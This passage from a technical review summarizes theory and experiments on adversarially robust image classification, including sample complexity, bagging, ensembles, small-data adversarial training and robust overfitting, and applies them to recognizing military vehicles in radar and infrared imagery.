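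A more flexible class of classifiers needs more examples. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of images that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Suppose a detector labels an image "vehicle" if its brightest pixel exceeds a threshold and "clutter" otherwise. Any single image can be labeled a vehicle by setting the threshold low enough, or clutter by setting it high enough. But if two images have brightest pixels of 120 and 180, no threshold labels the dimmer one a vehicle and the brighter one clutter, so these detectors have a VC dimension of 1. A linear classifier with one weight for each of the 16,384 pixels in an MSTAR image, plus a constant, has a VC dimension of 16,385.

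Write $V$ for the VC dimension, since $d$ already stands for the number of pixels. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, which theorists call the realizable setting, the best ordinary learner needs

$$n\approx C\,\frac{V+\log(1/\beta)}{\eta}$$

examples in the worst case, where $C$ is a constant. In the agnostic setting, every classifier may make some errors, and the learner only has to come within $\eta$ of the best one. The formula then has $\eta^2$ in place of $\eta$. The simplest learner, empirical risk minimization, picks a classifier with the fewest errors on the training images, and it nearly achieves these numbers.

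Robust empirical risk minimization counts a training image as an error if any permitted alteration makes the classifier mislabel it. Suppose the training set contains a clutter image whose brightest pixel is 120 and a vehicle image whose brightest pixel is 180. Ordinary minimization allows any brightness threshold between 120 and 180. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8, the robust version allows only thresholds between 128 and 172. Adversarial training only approximates this procedure, because PGD can miss a harmful alteration and the training lowers a smooth loss instead of the number of errors.

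Both kinds of minimization are proper learners, meaning they always return a classifier from the class they search. An improper learner may return a classifier outside that class. For example, it could train three linear classifiers and take a majority vote. The resulting border between "tank" and "truck" is usually bent, so no single linear classifier could produce it.

### A class that defeats robust risk minimization

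*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class with a VC dimension of 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it receives. In ordinary learning, where there is no attack, a proper learner is good enough.

A scaled-down version of the construction uses 300 tank images, far enough apart that no altered image could have come from two of them. Each classifier in the class labels every point "tank" except for 100 isolated points, called holes, each of which the attacker can reach from a different image. For every choice of 100 images, one classifier has holes near exactly those images, and no two classifiers share a hole. The VC dimension is at most 1 because every classifier gives the same label to any two holes that belong to one classifier, and holes that belong to different classifiers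 are never both labeled "not tank".

Now suppose only 200 of the 300 images occur in use, and one classifier has all its holes near the other 100. The learner sees 100 training examples. It can pick a classifier with no holes near those images, but it doesn't know which of the remaining images occur in use. On average, at least half of that classifier's 100 holes lie near images that occur in use, so the average robust error is at least 50 out of 200, or 25 percent. The full class contains a construction like this for every size of training set, so more images never solve the problem. In the theorem, any proper learner has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

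A majority vote among any three different classifiers solves this example. No two classifiers share a hole, so at most one of the three is wrong on any altered image, and the majority answer is always "tank". The resulting classifier lies outside the class, since every member of the class has 100 holes.

Montasser and colleagues also proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class with a finite VC dimension. Their learner used boosting, which trains classifiers one after another, giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Their bound on the number of examples grows with $V$ times the dual VC dimension, which can be exponential in $V$. For linear classifiers the two dimensions are about equal, so the bound grows with $V^2$, but for 128 by 128 images $V^2$ is already 268 million, before constants.

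### Voting over random subsets

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) replaces boosting with bagging. Bagging repeatedly samples the training images at random with replacement, so some images appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The learner applies robust risk minimization to each sample and takes a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. In the realizable setting, the robust error is at most a constant times $(V+\log(1/\beta))/n$. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to $V$, as it does in ordinary learning.

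The proof relies on the fact that an attacker can fool a single classifier with any hole near the image, but to fool a vote must find one altered image that fools at least half of the classifiers. For each new image, Montasser takes the most damaging alteration and measures the share of classifiers it fools. On average, the square of this share is at most a constant times $V/n$. Each classifier may have a hole near almost every image, but with enough examples most of the holes are in different places.

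Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same realizable result, with a shorter proof, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (September 2026). They also proved the best possible rate in the agnostic setting, where Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. In both settings, robust learning needs the same number of examples as ordinary PAC learning, up to a constant factor. The requirement can't be lower than that, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can't change anything.

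The theorems cover any set of permitted alterations that the learner knows in advance. The set could include reflectors at chosen positions or a rotated turret, as well as changes to pixels. The theorems apply only to two-class problems, so they would need to be extended to cover a recognizer for ten vehicles.

### Why the number of mistakes is limited

Hanneke and Shaeiri call their procedure binomial bagging. The learner tosses a coin for each training image to decide whether to keep it, then trains a robust classifier on the kept images. In its exact form, the procedure trains a robust classifier on each of the $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ images and takes a majority vote.

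To bound the error, Hanneke and Shaeiri remove one training image, form the vote from the rest and attack the removed image. They repeat this for every image and count the successful attacks, $q$. For each of these $q$ images, they fix one alteration that fooled the vote. They then count subsets in two ways to prove that $q$ is at most $60V$.

Half of all subsets omit a given image, and only the classifiers from those subsets vote on it. The vote was wrong on each of the $q$ altered images, so at least half of the voting classifiers were wrong each time. Classifiers from at least a quarter of all subsets therefore misclassify each altered image, which means that a classifier misclassifies at least $q/4$ altered images on average. Since no classifier can misclassify more than $q$, at least one subset in 16 must produce a classifier that misclassifies $q/5$ or more.

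A class with VC dimension $V$ can produce only a limited number of patterns of right and wrong answers on $q$ altered images, at most $(eq/V)^V$ once $q$ exceeds $V$. Some single pattern with at least $q/5$ mistakes must therefore come from at least $2^n/(16(eq/V)^V)$ subsets. But a classifier that trained on an image gets every permitted alteration of that image right. Every subset that leads to this pattern must have omitted all of the $q/5$ or more images on which the pattern has a mistake, and at most $2^{n-q/5}$ subsets do that. Putting the two counts together gives

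$$2^{q/5}\le16\Big(\frac{eq}{V}\Big)^V.$$

The left side doubles with every five more mistakes, while the right side grows only as a power of $q$. For $V=1$ and $q=60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,600, so 60 mistakes are impossible.

The classifiers have not trained on a new image, just as they have not trained on a removed one, so the expected robust error of the vote is at most about $60V/n$. Combining votes from growing portions of the training set turns this bound on the average error into a guarantee that holds with high probability.

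The argument depends on classifiers resisting every permitted alteration of their training images. Adversarially trained networks come fairly close. The CIFAR-10 network from the 2018 experiments on sample size correctly classified roughly 97 percent of its attacked training images, though a stronger attack might have found more failures.

### How this fits with the square-root gap

In the Gaussian model of the previous section, robust recognition can need on the order of $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as ordinary recognition. The new theorems don't contradict this, because they compare the hardest distribution for a robust learner with the hardest distribution for an ordinary one. The Gaussian result concerns a single kind of distribution, on which ordinary recognition is unusually easy.

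The robust requirement in the Gaussian model grows with $\sqrt d$, which is only 128 for 128 by 128 images. For the same images, a linear classifier on its worst distribution needs on the order of $V/\eta$ examples even without an attacker, or about 164,000 before constants for 10 percent error. The Gaussian requirement is far below this, so an attacker can multiply the requirement on an easy problem without raising the worst case. Bagging can't remove this increase in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound there applies to every learning algorithm.

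Vehicle images are one particular distribution, and apparently an easy one for ordinary recognition. Networks score about 99 percent on MSTAR after training on fewer than 300 images per class, even if part of that score comes from recognizing the grass in the background. The Gaussian comparison is therefore a better guide for planning a collection than the worst-case one.

The worst-case guarantee is uninformative at the size of a vehicle dataset. For a linear classifier on 128 by 128 images, $60V$ is 983,100. With 500 training images, the formula gives an upper limit of 1,966 on the robust error, but no error can exceed 1. The limit drops below 1 at about 983,000 images and below 10 percent at about 9.8 million. The constant of 60 is larger than necessary when $V$ is large. Solving the inequality above for $V=16{,}385$ gives about 32, which lowers the requirement for 10 percent error to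 about 5.3 million images. A neural network with millions of weights will usually have a much larger VC dimension than a linear classifier.

MSTAR also breaks the assumption of independent draws, because its training images are neighboring views of ten vehicles.

### The number of training runs

With 300 training images, exact binomial bagging would take about $2\times10^{90}$ training runs, one for each subset of the images. In practice the learner would train on a sample of the subsets, and the number it needs depends on the dual VC dimension. This is the largest number of classifiers for which every possible combination of answers occurs on some image, which reverses the roles of images and classifiers in the ordinary VC dimension. Montasser's procedure needs a number of runs proportional to the dual VC dimension, plus a term for the desired confidence.

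For linear classifiers, the dual VC dimension is about the same as $V$, so the theory requires about 16,000 robust training runs on MSTAR-sized images, times an unknown constant. In other classes the dual VC dimension can reach $2^{V+1}-1$, which is 2,047 for a VC dimension of only 10. Montasser proved that this dependence on the dual VC dimension is sometimes unavoidable. For every $V$ there are classes in which a learner that uses fewer runs than the dual VC dimension has a robust error above 20 percent with probability at least one third, no matter how many images it has. Ordinary learning needs a vote of only three runs.

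The runs are independent, so a laboratory can spread them over many processors, which the 2019 boosting method didn't allow. After deployment, every member of the vote still has to run on each new image, which is a serious burden on small hardware.

Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a single classifier can replace the vote for classes with a finite projection number $k$. In such a class, some classifier matches the majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction $1/k$ of the votes differ from it. The learner returns that classifier, but it needs roughly $k\log k$ times as many examples.

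### Tests on neural networks

The theoretical number of runs is a worst-case figure, and ten networks might already help. The closest experiment to bagged adversarial training is an early one. In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017) trained ten networks on separate random draws from CIFAR-10, each containing about 63 percent of the distinct images. They averaged the networks' output probabilities and attacked the ensemble with the fast gradient sign method and an eight-step version of it. Under the eight-step attack, bagging with adversarial training scored 70.2 percent, against 31.1 percent for a single adversarially trained network.

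That apparently huge gain probably came from a failing attack. Bagging without adversarial training did slightly better, at 71.7 percent. The eight-step attack also did less damage to the ensembles when it used the gradients of all ten networks than when it used the gradient of just one. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) later ran a much longer attack on a pair of ordinarily trained networks, and the pair's accuracy was 2 percent after 500 steps of PGD. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) also judged the attacks of Strauss and colleagues too weak.

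Both later teams combined adversarially trained networks and tested them with stronger attacks. The table shows their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training with different loss functions. The mixed vote is compared with its best member.

| Combination | Source | Single network | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks, trained separately and averaged | Grefenstette and colleagues | 44% | 47% |
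| Two networks, trained jointly as one model | Grefenstette and colleagues | 44% | 52% |
| Three TRADES networks, outputs summed | Devvrit and colleagues | 54.1% | 56.4% |
| Three MART networks, outputs summed | Devvrit and colleagues | 54.9% | 55.7% |
| One PGD, one TRADES and one MART network, majority vote | Devvrit and colleagues | 54.9% | 57.3% |

Combining separately trained networks added between one and three percentage points. Grefenstette and colleagues found that a combined pair reached 47 percent, but so did a single wider network with about as many weights as the pair, so the gain may have come from size alone.

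Devvrit and colleagues investigated why the gains are small. They attacked each network in a pair separately and compared the directions in which the attacks changed the images, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two TRADES networks scored 0.49, while a TRADES network and one trained with plain PGD scored 0.20. Two random directions would almost always score within a few hundredths of zero, because CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. The networks therefore share many of their weaknesses, especially if they were trained with the same method, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

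How the outputs were combined also mattered. When Devvrit and colleagues summed the outputs of the PGD, TRADES and MART networks, robust accuracy fell to 51.9 percent, because the attack could make the PGD network confident enough in a wrong answer to outweigh the other two. A majority vote counts each network equally, regardless of its confidence.

The largest gain in the table, from 44 to 52 percent, came from joint training, where each attack during training targets the pair as a whole. Grefenstette and colleagues also trained four networks jointly. Under their strongest attack, the networks scored 24 to 44 percent individually and about 50 percent together. The networks had evidently learned to compensate for one another's weaknesses, as the classifiers with separate holes do in the theory.

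Every network in the table trained on the full set of images, so these experiments don't show whether training on random subsets would make the networks' weaknesses differ more. Hanneke and Shaeiri list this as an open question. No one appears to have tested it on radar or infrared images of vehicles either.

When the dataset is small, each network in the vote may lose more from training on only half the images than the vote gains back. Half of MSTAR is about 1,370 images, or some 137 per class. A laboratory could test this by training ten networks on random halves and ten on the full set from different random starting weights, then attacking both votes. The attack has to target the vote itself, which Devvrit and colleagues do by repeatedly attacking the least confident network among those that still give the right answer.

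### Tolerating a small share of bad alterations

A laboratory could instead aim for a weaker kind of robustness. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) draws alterations at random within the budget and counts an image as a failure only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of them fool the classifier. With $\rho=0.01$, the classifier must withstand at least 99 percent of the random alterations to an image.

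Random changes are much easier to resist because their effects on different pixels mostly cancel. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 1/4 reduces the margin by about 2.26 standard deviations. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 1/4 at random, the margin typically shifts by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

The weaker goal can also need fewer examples. Robey and colleagues constructed classes in which probabilistic robustness takes a fixed number of examples, while the number needed for full robustness can grow without limit. This doesn't hold for every class. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) proved in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that for any $\rho$ below 1, there is a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn to this standard. The difficulty comes from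 the sharp cutoff at $\rho$. If the penalty rises gradually with the share of harmful alterations, ordinary risk minimization works with close to the usual number of examples.

On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues' probabilistic method classified 93.8 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 88.6 percent of images passed the 99 percent test. The corresponding figures for PGD training were 84.4 and 82.3 percent. Under a PGD attack, however, the probabilistic method's accuracy was 0.7 percent, compared with 47.1 percent for PGD training.

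*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on seven sets of everyday images and found the same asymmetry. Adversarial training usually improved both kinds of robustness, while probabilistic training did little against a deliberate attack, in which an enemy searches for an alteration that works. The probabilistic methods kept higher standard accuracy and had a smaller gap between training and test performance, which would help when images are scarce. They suit a recognizer that has to cope with sensor noise rather than deliberate attacks.

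## Deciding whether to train adversarially on a small set

A laboratory that has 300 images and cannot expect to get more has to choose between ordinary and adversarial training. Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy somewhat, but researchers have generally assumed that it at least raises robust accuracy. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved that it can lower both when the training set is small and the attack removes information about the class.

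Directed attacks hide some of what identifies an object, which makes the task harder for any classifier. Examples are a black square over part of the object, motion blur on a flying bird, and lighting that leaves the bird in shadow. A directed attack still has to leave enough of the object for its class to be clear. A PGD alteration within 8/255 hides nothing and mostly exploits the weights of one particular network.

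### One reliable clue among a thousand numbers

In Clarysse and colleagues' model, an image is a list of $d$ numbers and its class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Only the first number depends on the class. The rest are noise:

$$x=\big(y\,\tfrac r2,\ \tilde x\big),\qquad \tilde x\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I_{d-1}).$$

The attacker may change only the first number, by at most the test budget $\varepsilon_{te}$. This budget is smaller than $r/2$, so the attacker can weaken the clue but never reverse it. A classifier that used only the first number would never make a mistake, even under attack.

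The learner is given no information about which number matters. It picks the linear classifier with the largest margin, the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training image. If there are fewer images than dimensions, the noise also separates the two classes in the training set by chance. The margin of this chance separation, $\gamma$, is about $\sigma\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$ for $n$ images. The classifier weights the clue and the chance pattern in the noise in the ratio of $r/2$ to $\gamma$.

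Adversarial training with budget $\varepsilon_{tr}$ shrinks the clue in every training image to $r/2-\varepsilon_{tr}$ and leaves the noise alone. The classifier therefore relies less on the clue and more on the chance pattern, which is useless on new images. For a new image under attack, the clue adds $(r/2-\varepsilon_{tr})(r/2-\varepsilon_{te})$ to the score of the correct class, while the chance pattern adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma\gamma$. The robust error is the probability that the noise outweighs the clue:

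$$\text{robust error}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2-\varepsilon_{tr}}{\varphi}\right),\qquad \varphi=\frac{\sigma\gamma}{r/2-\varepsilon_{te}},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. As long as $n$ is below $d-1$, every increase in the training budget raises the robust error.

Suppose $d=1000$, $n=50$, $r=12$, $\sigma=1$ and the test budget is 5. Then $r/2-\varepsilon_{te}=1$, so $\varphi$ is about $\sqrt{999/50}=4.47$. Ordinary training gives a robust error of $\Phi(-6/4.47)$, or 9 percent. Training at the full budget gives $\Phi(-1/4.47)$, or 41 percent. The exact value of $\varphi$ depends on which 50 images are in the training set. The theorem bounds it between about 3.1 and 5.9 for at least 95 percent of training sets, giving 3 to 15 percent error after ordinary training and 37 to 43 percent after adversarial training.

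The table applies the same formula to other training budgets and set sizes.

| Training budget | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 27% | 9% | 3% |
| 1 | 31% | 13% | 6% |
| 3 | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| 5 (equal to the test budget) | 46% | 41% | 38% |

The harm is smaller at 10 images than at 50 only because ordinary training also does badly there.

### Standard error plus susceptibility

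Clarysse and colleagues explain the harm by splitting robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}\le\text{standard error}+\text{susceptibility}.$$

Susceptibility is the share of images on which the attack can change the classifier's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. Some images count toward both parts, so the sum can exceed the robust error. If susceptibility counts only the images that the classifier got right before the attack, the two parts add up to exactly the robust error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) call this smaller share the boundary error in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* and designed the TRADES training method around it.

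Adversarial training often reduces susceptibility, but it can still increase robust error. If the signal in the linear model is half as strong ($r=6$) and both budgets are 2.5, susceptibility falls from about 37 to 21 percent, but standard error rises from 2 to 37 percent and robust error from 37 to 48 percent. In the example with $r=12$, susceptibility also rises, from 9 to about 40 percent, because ordinary training had already produced a classifier close to the ideal one.

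### Masked objects, darkened birds and hand poses

To test the idea on photographs, Clarysse and colleagues trained networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 per class. The attacker could black out any 2×2-pixel square in a 32×32 image, and the researchers tested every position. Each cell gives the result of ordinary training, then adversarial training.

| Network | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
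|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 64% → 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 60% → 65% |

Adversarial training made all four networks less susceptible to attack but raised their robust error by 2 to 8 points. Searching more thoroughly for damaging masks during training raised it further. With larger subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave lower robust error than standard training, but Clarysse and colleagues plot the crossover without stating the subset size at which it occurs.

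These networks got at least 40 percent of unaltered images wrong, so they were too inaccurate to deploy anyway. The bird experiments are more worrying because ordinary training worked well in them. Clarysse and colleagues pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto random backgrounds and started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Even with the smallest training sets, ordinary training produced networks that got fewer than 10 percent of unaltered images wrong.

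One attack brightened or darkened the bird by up to 30 percent of the full brightness range. Against this attack, adversarial training did worse than ordinary training with fewer than about 200 images in total, and better with more. The other attack blurred the bird as if it were moving, and against it adversarial training hurt with 20 images but already helped with 50. Stopping training early reduced the harm but didn't remove it. With 20 images and the lighting attack, robust error was still 33.5 percent after adversarial training, compared with 29.1 percent after ordinary training.

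In a smaller experiment, Clarysse and colleagues trained a linear classifier on near-infrared images of hands in two poses. The 300 training images showed only ten people, and the test images showed ten others. Because the classifier was linear, they could display its weights as a picture. Training against larger masks raised the robust error and put more weight on the background around the hand.

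As a control in the 2023 conference version, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang tested the bird networks against undirected attacks, which make small changes to any pixels. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy against these attacks even with 20 training images. The ordinarily trained networks misclassified every attacked image, even when each pixel could change by at most 2/255. So a small training set is no reason to skip adversarial training if the expected attack is a computed pixel pattern.

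### When more images widen the gap in standard accuracy

If adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, collecting more images might restore it. Theorists disagree about this because they make different assumptions about the attacker and measure the loss differently.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave lower accuracy on unaltered images than ordinary training, but that the gap shrank as the labeled set grew. On the full set, adversarial training still reached only 87.3 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for ordinary training. Their explanation assumes that alterations never change an image's true label and that some classifier labels every image correctly, with or without an attack. Under those assumptions, any loss of accuracy must come from having too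 little data.

They show how this can happen in linear regression, where a model predicts a number by weighting features. Suppose the true weights of two features are 4 and 0, and the training set contains no information about either. A learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit the data will set both to 0. Now add one correctly labeled example in which both features equal 1. This example shows only that the weights add up to 4, so the learner chooses 2 and 2. The first weight is now closer to the truth and the second is further away. If the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first, the average squared error on new data goes up, even though the added example was correct. Enough varied examples would determine both weights and remove the problem.

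Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with a Gaussian model like the one used earlier to estimate sample sizes. If the budget exceeds the signal in every pixel, the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers grows with every added example. If the budget is smaller than the signal, the gap grows up to some number of examples and then closes.

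These results depend on a cap on each weight and an unusual loss that keeps falling as the score of the correct class rises. Under these conditions, the robust classifier uses a pixel only if its average over the training images exceeds the budget. When the true signal is below the budget, the average also settles below the budget as data is added, so the robust classifier drops pixels that the ordinary one keeps.

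The gap in this loss can widen without lowering accuracy. With a signal of 1, noise of 11.3 and a budget of 1/4, the gap grows until about 400 examples. But on a 128 by 128 image, both classifiers already separate the classes by about seven standard deviations at 100 examples, so neither makes errors on unaltered images.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) also reports that, for budgets just below the signal, the robust classifier's standard loss falls, rises and falls again as data are added. The proof uses a formula from Chen and colleagues that gives a pixel a full weight of the wrong sign when its average is below the budget. A weight of zero does better. For example, with an average of 0.5, a budget of 1 and weights capped at 1, it reduces the adversarial loss from 1.5 to 0. With that correction, this pattern disappears from the linear-loss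 model, while the results for weaker and stronger attackers keep their general shape. However, simulations by Min and colleagues that count errors directly show a temporary rise at some budgets below the signal.

They also constructed an example in which more data causes more errors. Each of 100 columns has a point of one class slightly above a line and a point of the other class the same distance below it. If the perturbation budget is larger than the gap between the two points, protecting the upper one means moving the boundary below the lower one, which the classifier then gets wrong. Each newly sampled column adds another mistake. The average standard error is about 5 percent with 10 training points and about 48 percent with 300.

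*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that, in its model, adding training examples whose signal is smaller than the perturbation budget lowers robust accuracy, even on test examples with a stronger signal.

The important quantity in most of these models is the size of the budget relative to the difference between the classes. Suppose the average images of two armored vehicles differ by 10 brightness levels at the pixels that distinguish them. Each average is then 5 levels from the midpoint, and a budget of 8 levels exceeds that distance. More images of the same two vehicles might not restore standard accuracy, and it would be better to try a smaller training budget.

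### Which forms of concealment resemble directed attacks

No published study appears to have compared ordinary and adversarial training on small vehicle sets under directed attacks, so applying the results on birds and hands to vehicles is an inference.

Camouflage netting, cut branches and trees in front of a vehicle cover parts of it, much as the masks do. Smoke and deep shadow reduce its contrast in daylight images, thermal screens reduce its contrast in infrared, and radar-absorbing material weakens the echoes that identify it. All of these remove class information, so they are the cases where adversarial training on a small set might backfire.

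Bolted-on reflectors are harder to categorize because they add false echoes, but a strong one can also drown out the real echoes around it. A rotated turret changes a vehicle's appearance without hiding much, which is more like moving the whole object in the picture. Raghunathan and colleagues tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts on the full CIFAR-10 set. Training on the worst of ten random movements raised robust accuracy from 0.2 to 73.9 percent and standard accuracy from 94.6 to 95.0 percent.

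MSTAR has 232 to 299 training images per class, which is above the crossover of about 100 per class for darkened birds. This is only mildly reassuring, because the bird networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may help less with radar images, and most MSTAR classes show a single vehicle. SAMPLE, with about 80 training pairs per class, and a rare launcher with 40 images are both below the crossover.

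### Sweeping the training budget from zero

The laboratory should first write down the attack it expects and turn it into a search. For netting, the search could try many positions for background texture covering up to a fifth of the vehicle. The choice of attack matters because, as *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) points out, adversarial training mostly protects against the kinds of alteration used in training.

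The next step is to train an ordinary network as a baseline and tune it as carefully as the robust ones. For both kinds of training, Clarysse and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that gave the lowest robust error on held-out images. A reasonable sweep uses training budgets of zero, a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the test budget. Three random starts at each budget make 15 training runs, which is manageable with a few hundred images.

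The laboratory should then test every network with the same attack at the full test budget, whatever budget it was trained with. If possible, the held-out images should show different vehicles from those in the training images. If robust error is lowest at a training budget of zero, the laboratory should use the baseline network. If it is lowest at half the test budget, the common practice of training at the full test budget would have produced a worse recognizer. With few held-out images, a difference of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

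Recording standard error and susceptibility separately helps explain the result. If susceptibility falls but standard error rises faster, the network is probably in the small-sample regime that Clarysse and colleagues describe. Repeating the sweep on half the images tests this. If adversarial training does much more harm with half the images than with all of them, the crossover may be close, and the next batch of images could make adversarial training worthwhile.

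The sweep can also include training attacks that differ from the expected one. In 2023, Clarysse and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that with few images it may be best to avoid training on any attack that removes much class information, even if the recognizer will face that attack. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) offer some indirect support in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*. They found that defending linear classifiers against changes in some directions, but not others, lowers accuracy. A laboratory expecting netting could therefore train one network on masks, another on small rotations and a third on a low pixel budget, and test all three against the netting.

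## Training without robust overfitting

Adversarial training makes many passes, called epochs, over the same images. Robust accuracy on new images usually peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on every set of photographs they tried.

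Training on CIFAR-10 lasted 200 epochs, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, fell by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error dropped to 43.2 percent shortly after the first reduction, then climbed to 51.4 percent by the end. On ImageNet, further training of an already robust network, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, raised its robust error from a low of 62.7 percent to 85.5 percent.

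This rarely happens in ordinary deep learning. Even when a network trains until it gets every training image right, its error on new images usually keeps falling slightly or levels off. Practitioners therefore tend to train for as long as they can and keep the final network. Doing the same in adversarial training can lose much of the robustness.

Robust overfitting may not show up in standard accuracy, which is measured on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, standard error fell from 13.9 to 13.4 percent over the same epochs in which robust error rose by eight percentage points. A laboratory that tracked only standard accuracy would keep training and end up with a less robust network.

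Robust overfitting had also distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES seemed clearly better than plain PGD training because its published robust error was 43.4 percent, but that figure came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error was 50.6 percent. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, reached 42.3 percent against the attack from the TRADES paper.

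### Which training images cause it

A shortage of images is the obvious possible cause of robust overfitting. If the training set is too small to determine a robust classifier, the network can lower its loss only by memorizing individual images. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found evidence for this in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, where robust overfitting disappeared once they added 500,000 pseudo-labeled photographs to CIFAR-10. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also attributes the problem to statistical error, the mismatch between a finite training set and the distribution behind it, and accounts for that error in the training objective.

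The size of the training set is a poor predictor of how severe robust overfitting will be. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, yet Rice and colleagues measured a loss of 6.7 points in robust accuracy on it, compared with 8.2 on CIFAR-10. The largest loss was on ImageNet, which has over a million images.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) tested the idea directly in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*. They scored each image by the share of epochs in which the network classified its attacked version correctly, and called low-scoring images low-quality. Many of these look ambiguous even to a person. Dong and colleagues then removed images from CIFAR-10, starting with the lowest-scoring, and retrained from scratch. Robust overfitting disappeared after they removed about 30 percent of the images for PGD training, or about 50 percent for TRADES. When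 they removed images at random instead, it remained prominent at most set sizes.

A small training set doesn't cause robust overfitting by itself. Training on the better half of CIFAR-10 produced almost none, while training on the full set produced plenty. Robust overfitting seems to depend on how many images the network can fit only by memorizing them. Additional data may help by supplying images similar to an unusual one, so that the network can learn a general feature from the group.

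*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* provides good evidence of memorization. It ranks CIFAR-10 images by how often the network misclassifies their unaltered versions during training. The network's robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images approached 100 percent when they were in the training set and was about zero when they were left out. But the network classified many easy images correctly under attack without having trained on them.

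Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.6 percent standard accuracy, but adversarial training on the same images gave only 8.7 percent robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. Adversarial training on the 10,000 easiest images gave 39.6 percent robust accuracy. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) had reported a similar failure and found that changing the optimizer didn't fix it.

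Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They removed training images based on their current loss. Removing high-loss images just before robust overfitting began didn't prevent it, but removing low-loss images throughout training did. They argue that the attack has become too weak for the network on the low-loss images, so training on them no longer helps make it robust.

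The two accounts may partly describe the same images. Yu and colleagues traced most of the harm to images whose loss became low only after the learning rate was cut. A hard image that the network memorizes late in training would follow this pattern, and ignoring the image once its loss is low would keep the network from fully memorizing it. This doesn't explain why removing high-loss images failed, so the disagreement isn't settled.

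Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) look at features instead of images in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so detecting wheels helps a network rule out birds and frogs. But wheels also raise the score for "truck" when the correct answer is "car", and the usual training label counts any probability on "truck" as an error. Early in training, the network increasingly uses such shared features. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by dropping them. In their main experiment, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of 200, and the use of shared features declined afterward. If the same happens with military vehicles, a network might stop using what a T-62 and a T-72 have in common and rely on small details of each one.

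The severity of robust overfitting depends on the perturbation budget. Wei and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both found severe robust overfitting at 8/255 and little at 2/255. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a simplified two-layer transformer can fit its attacked training images almost perfectly and still be robust on new ones, provided the budget is small enough relative to the signal. A laboratory that finds severe robust overfitting could therefore try a smaller training budget, as in the sweep described in the previous section.

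### Remedies in the order to try them

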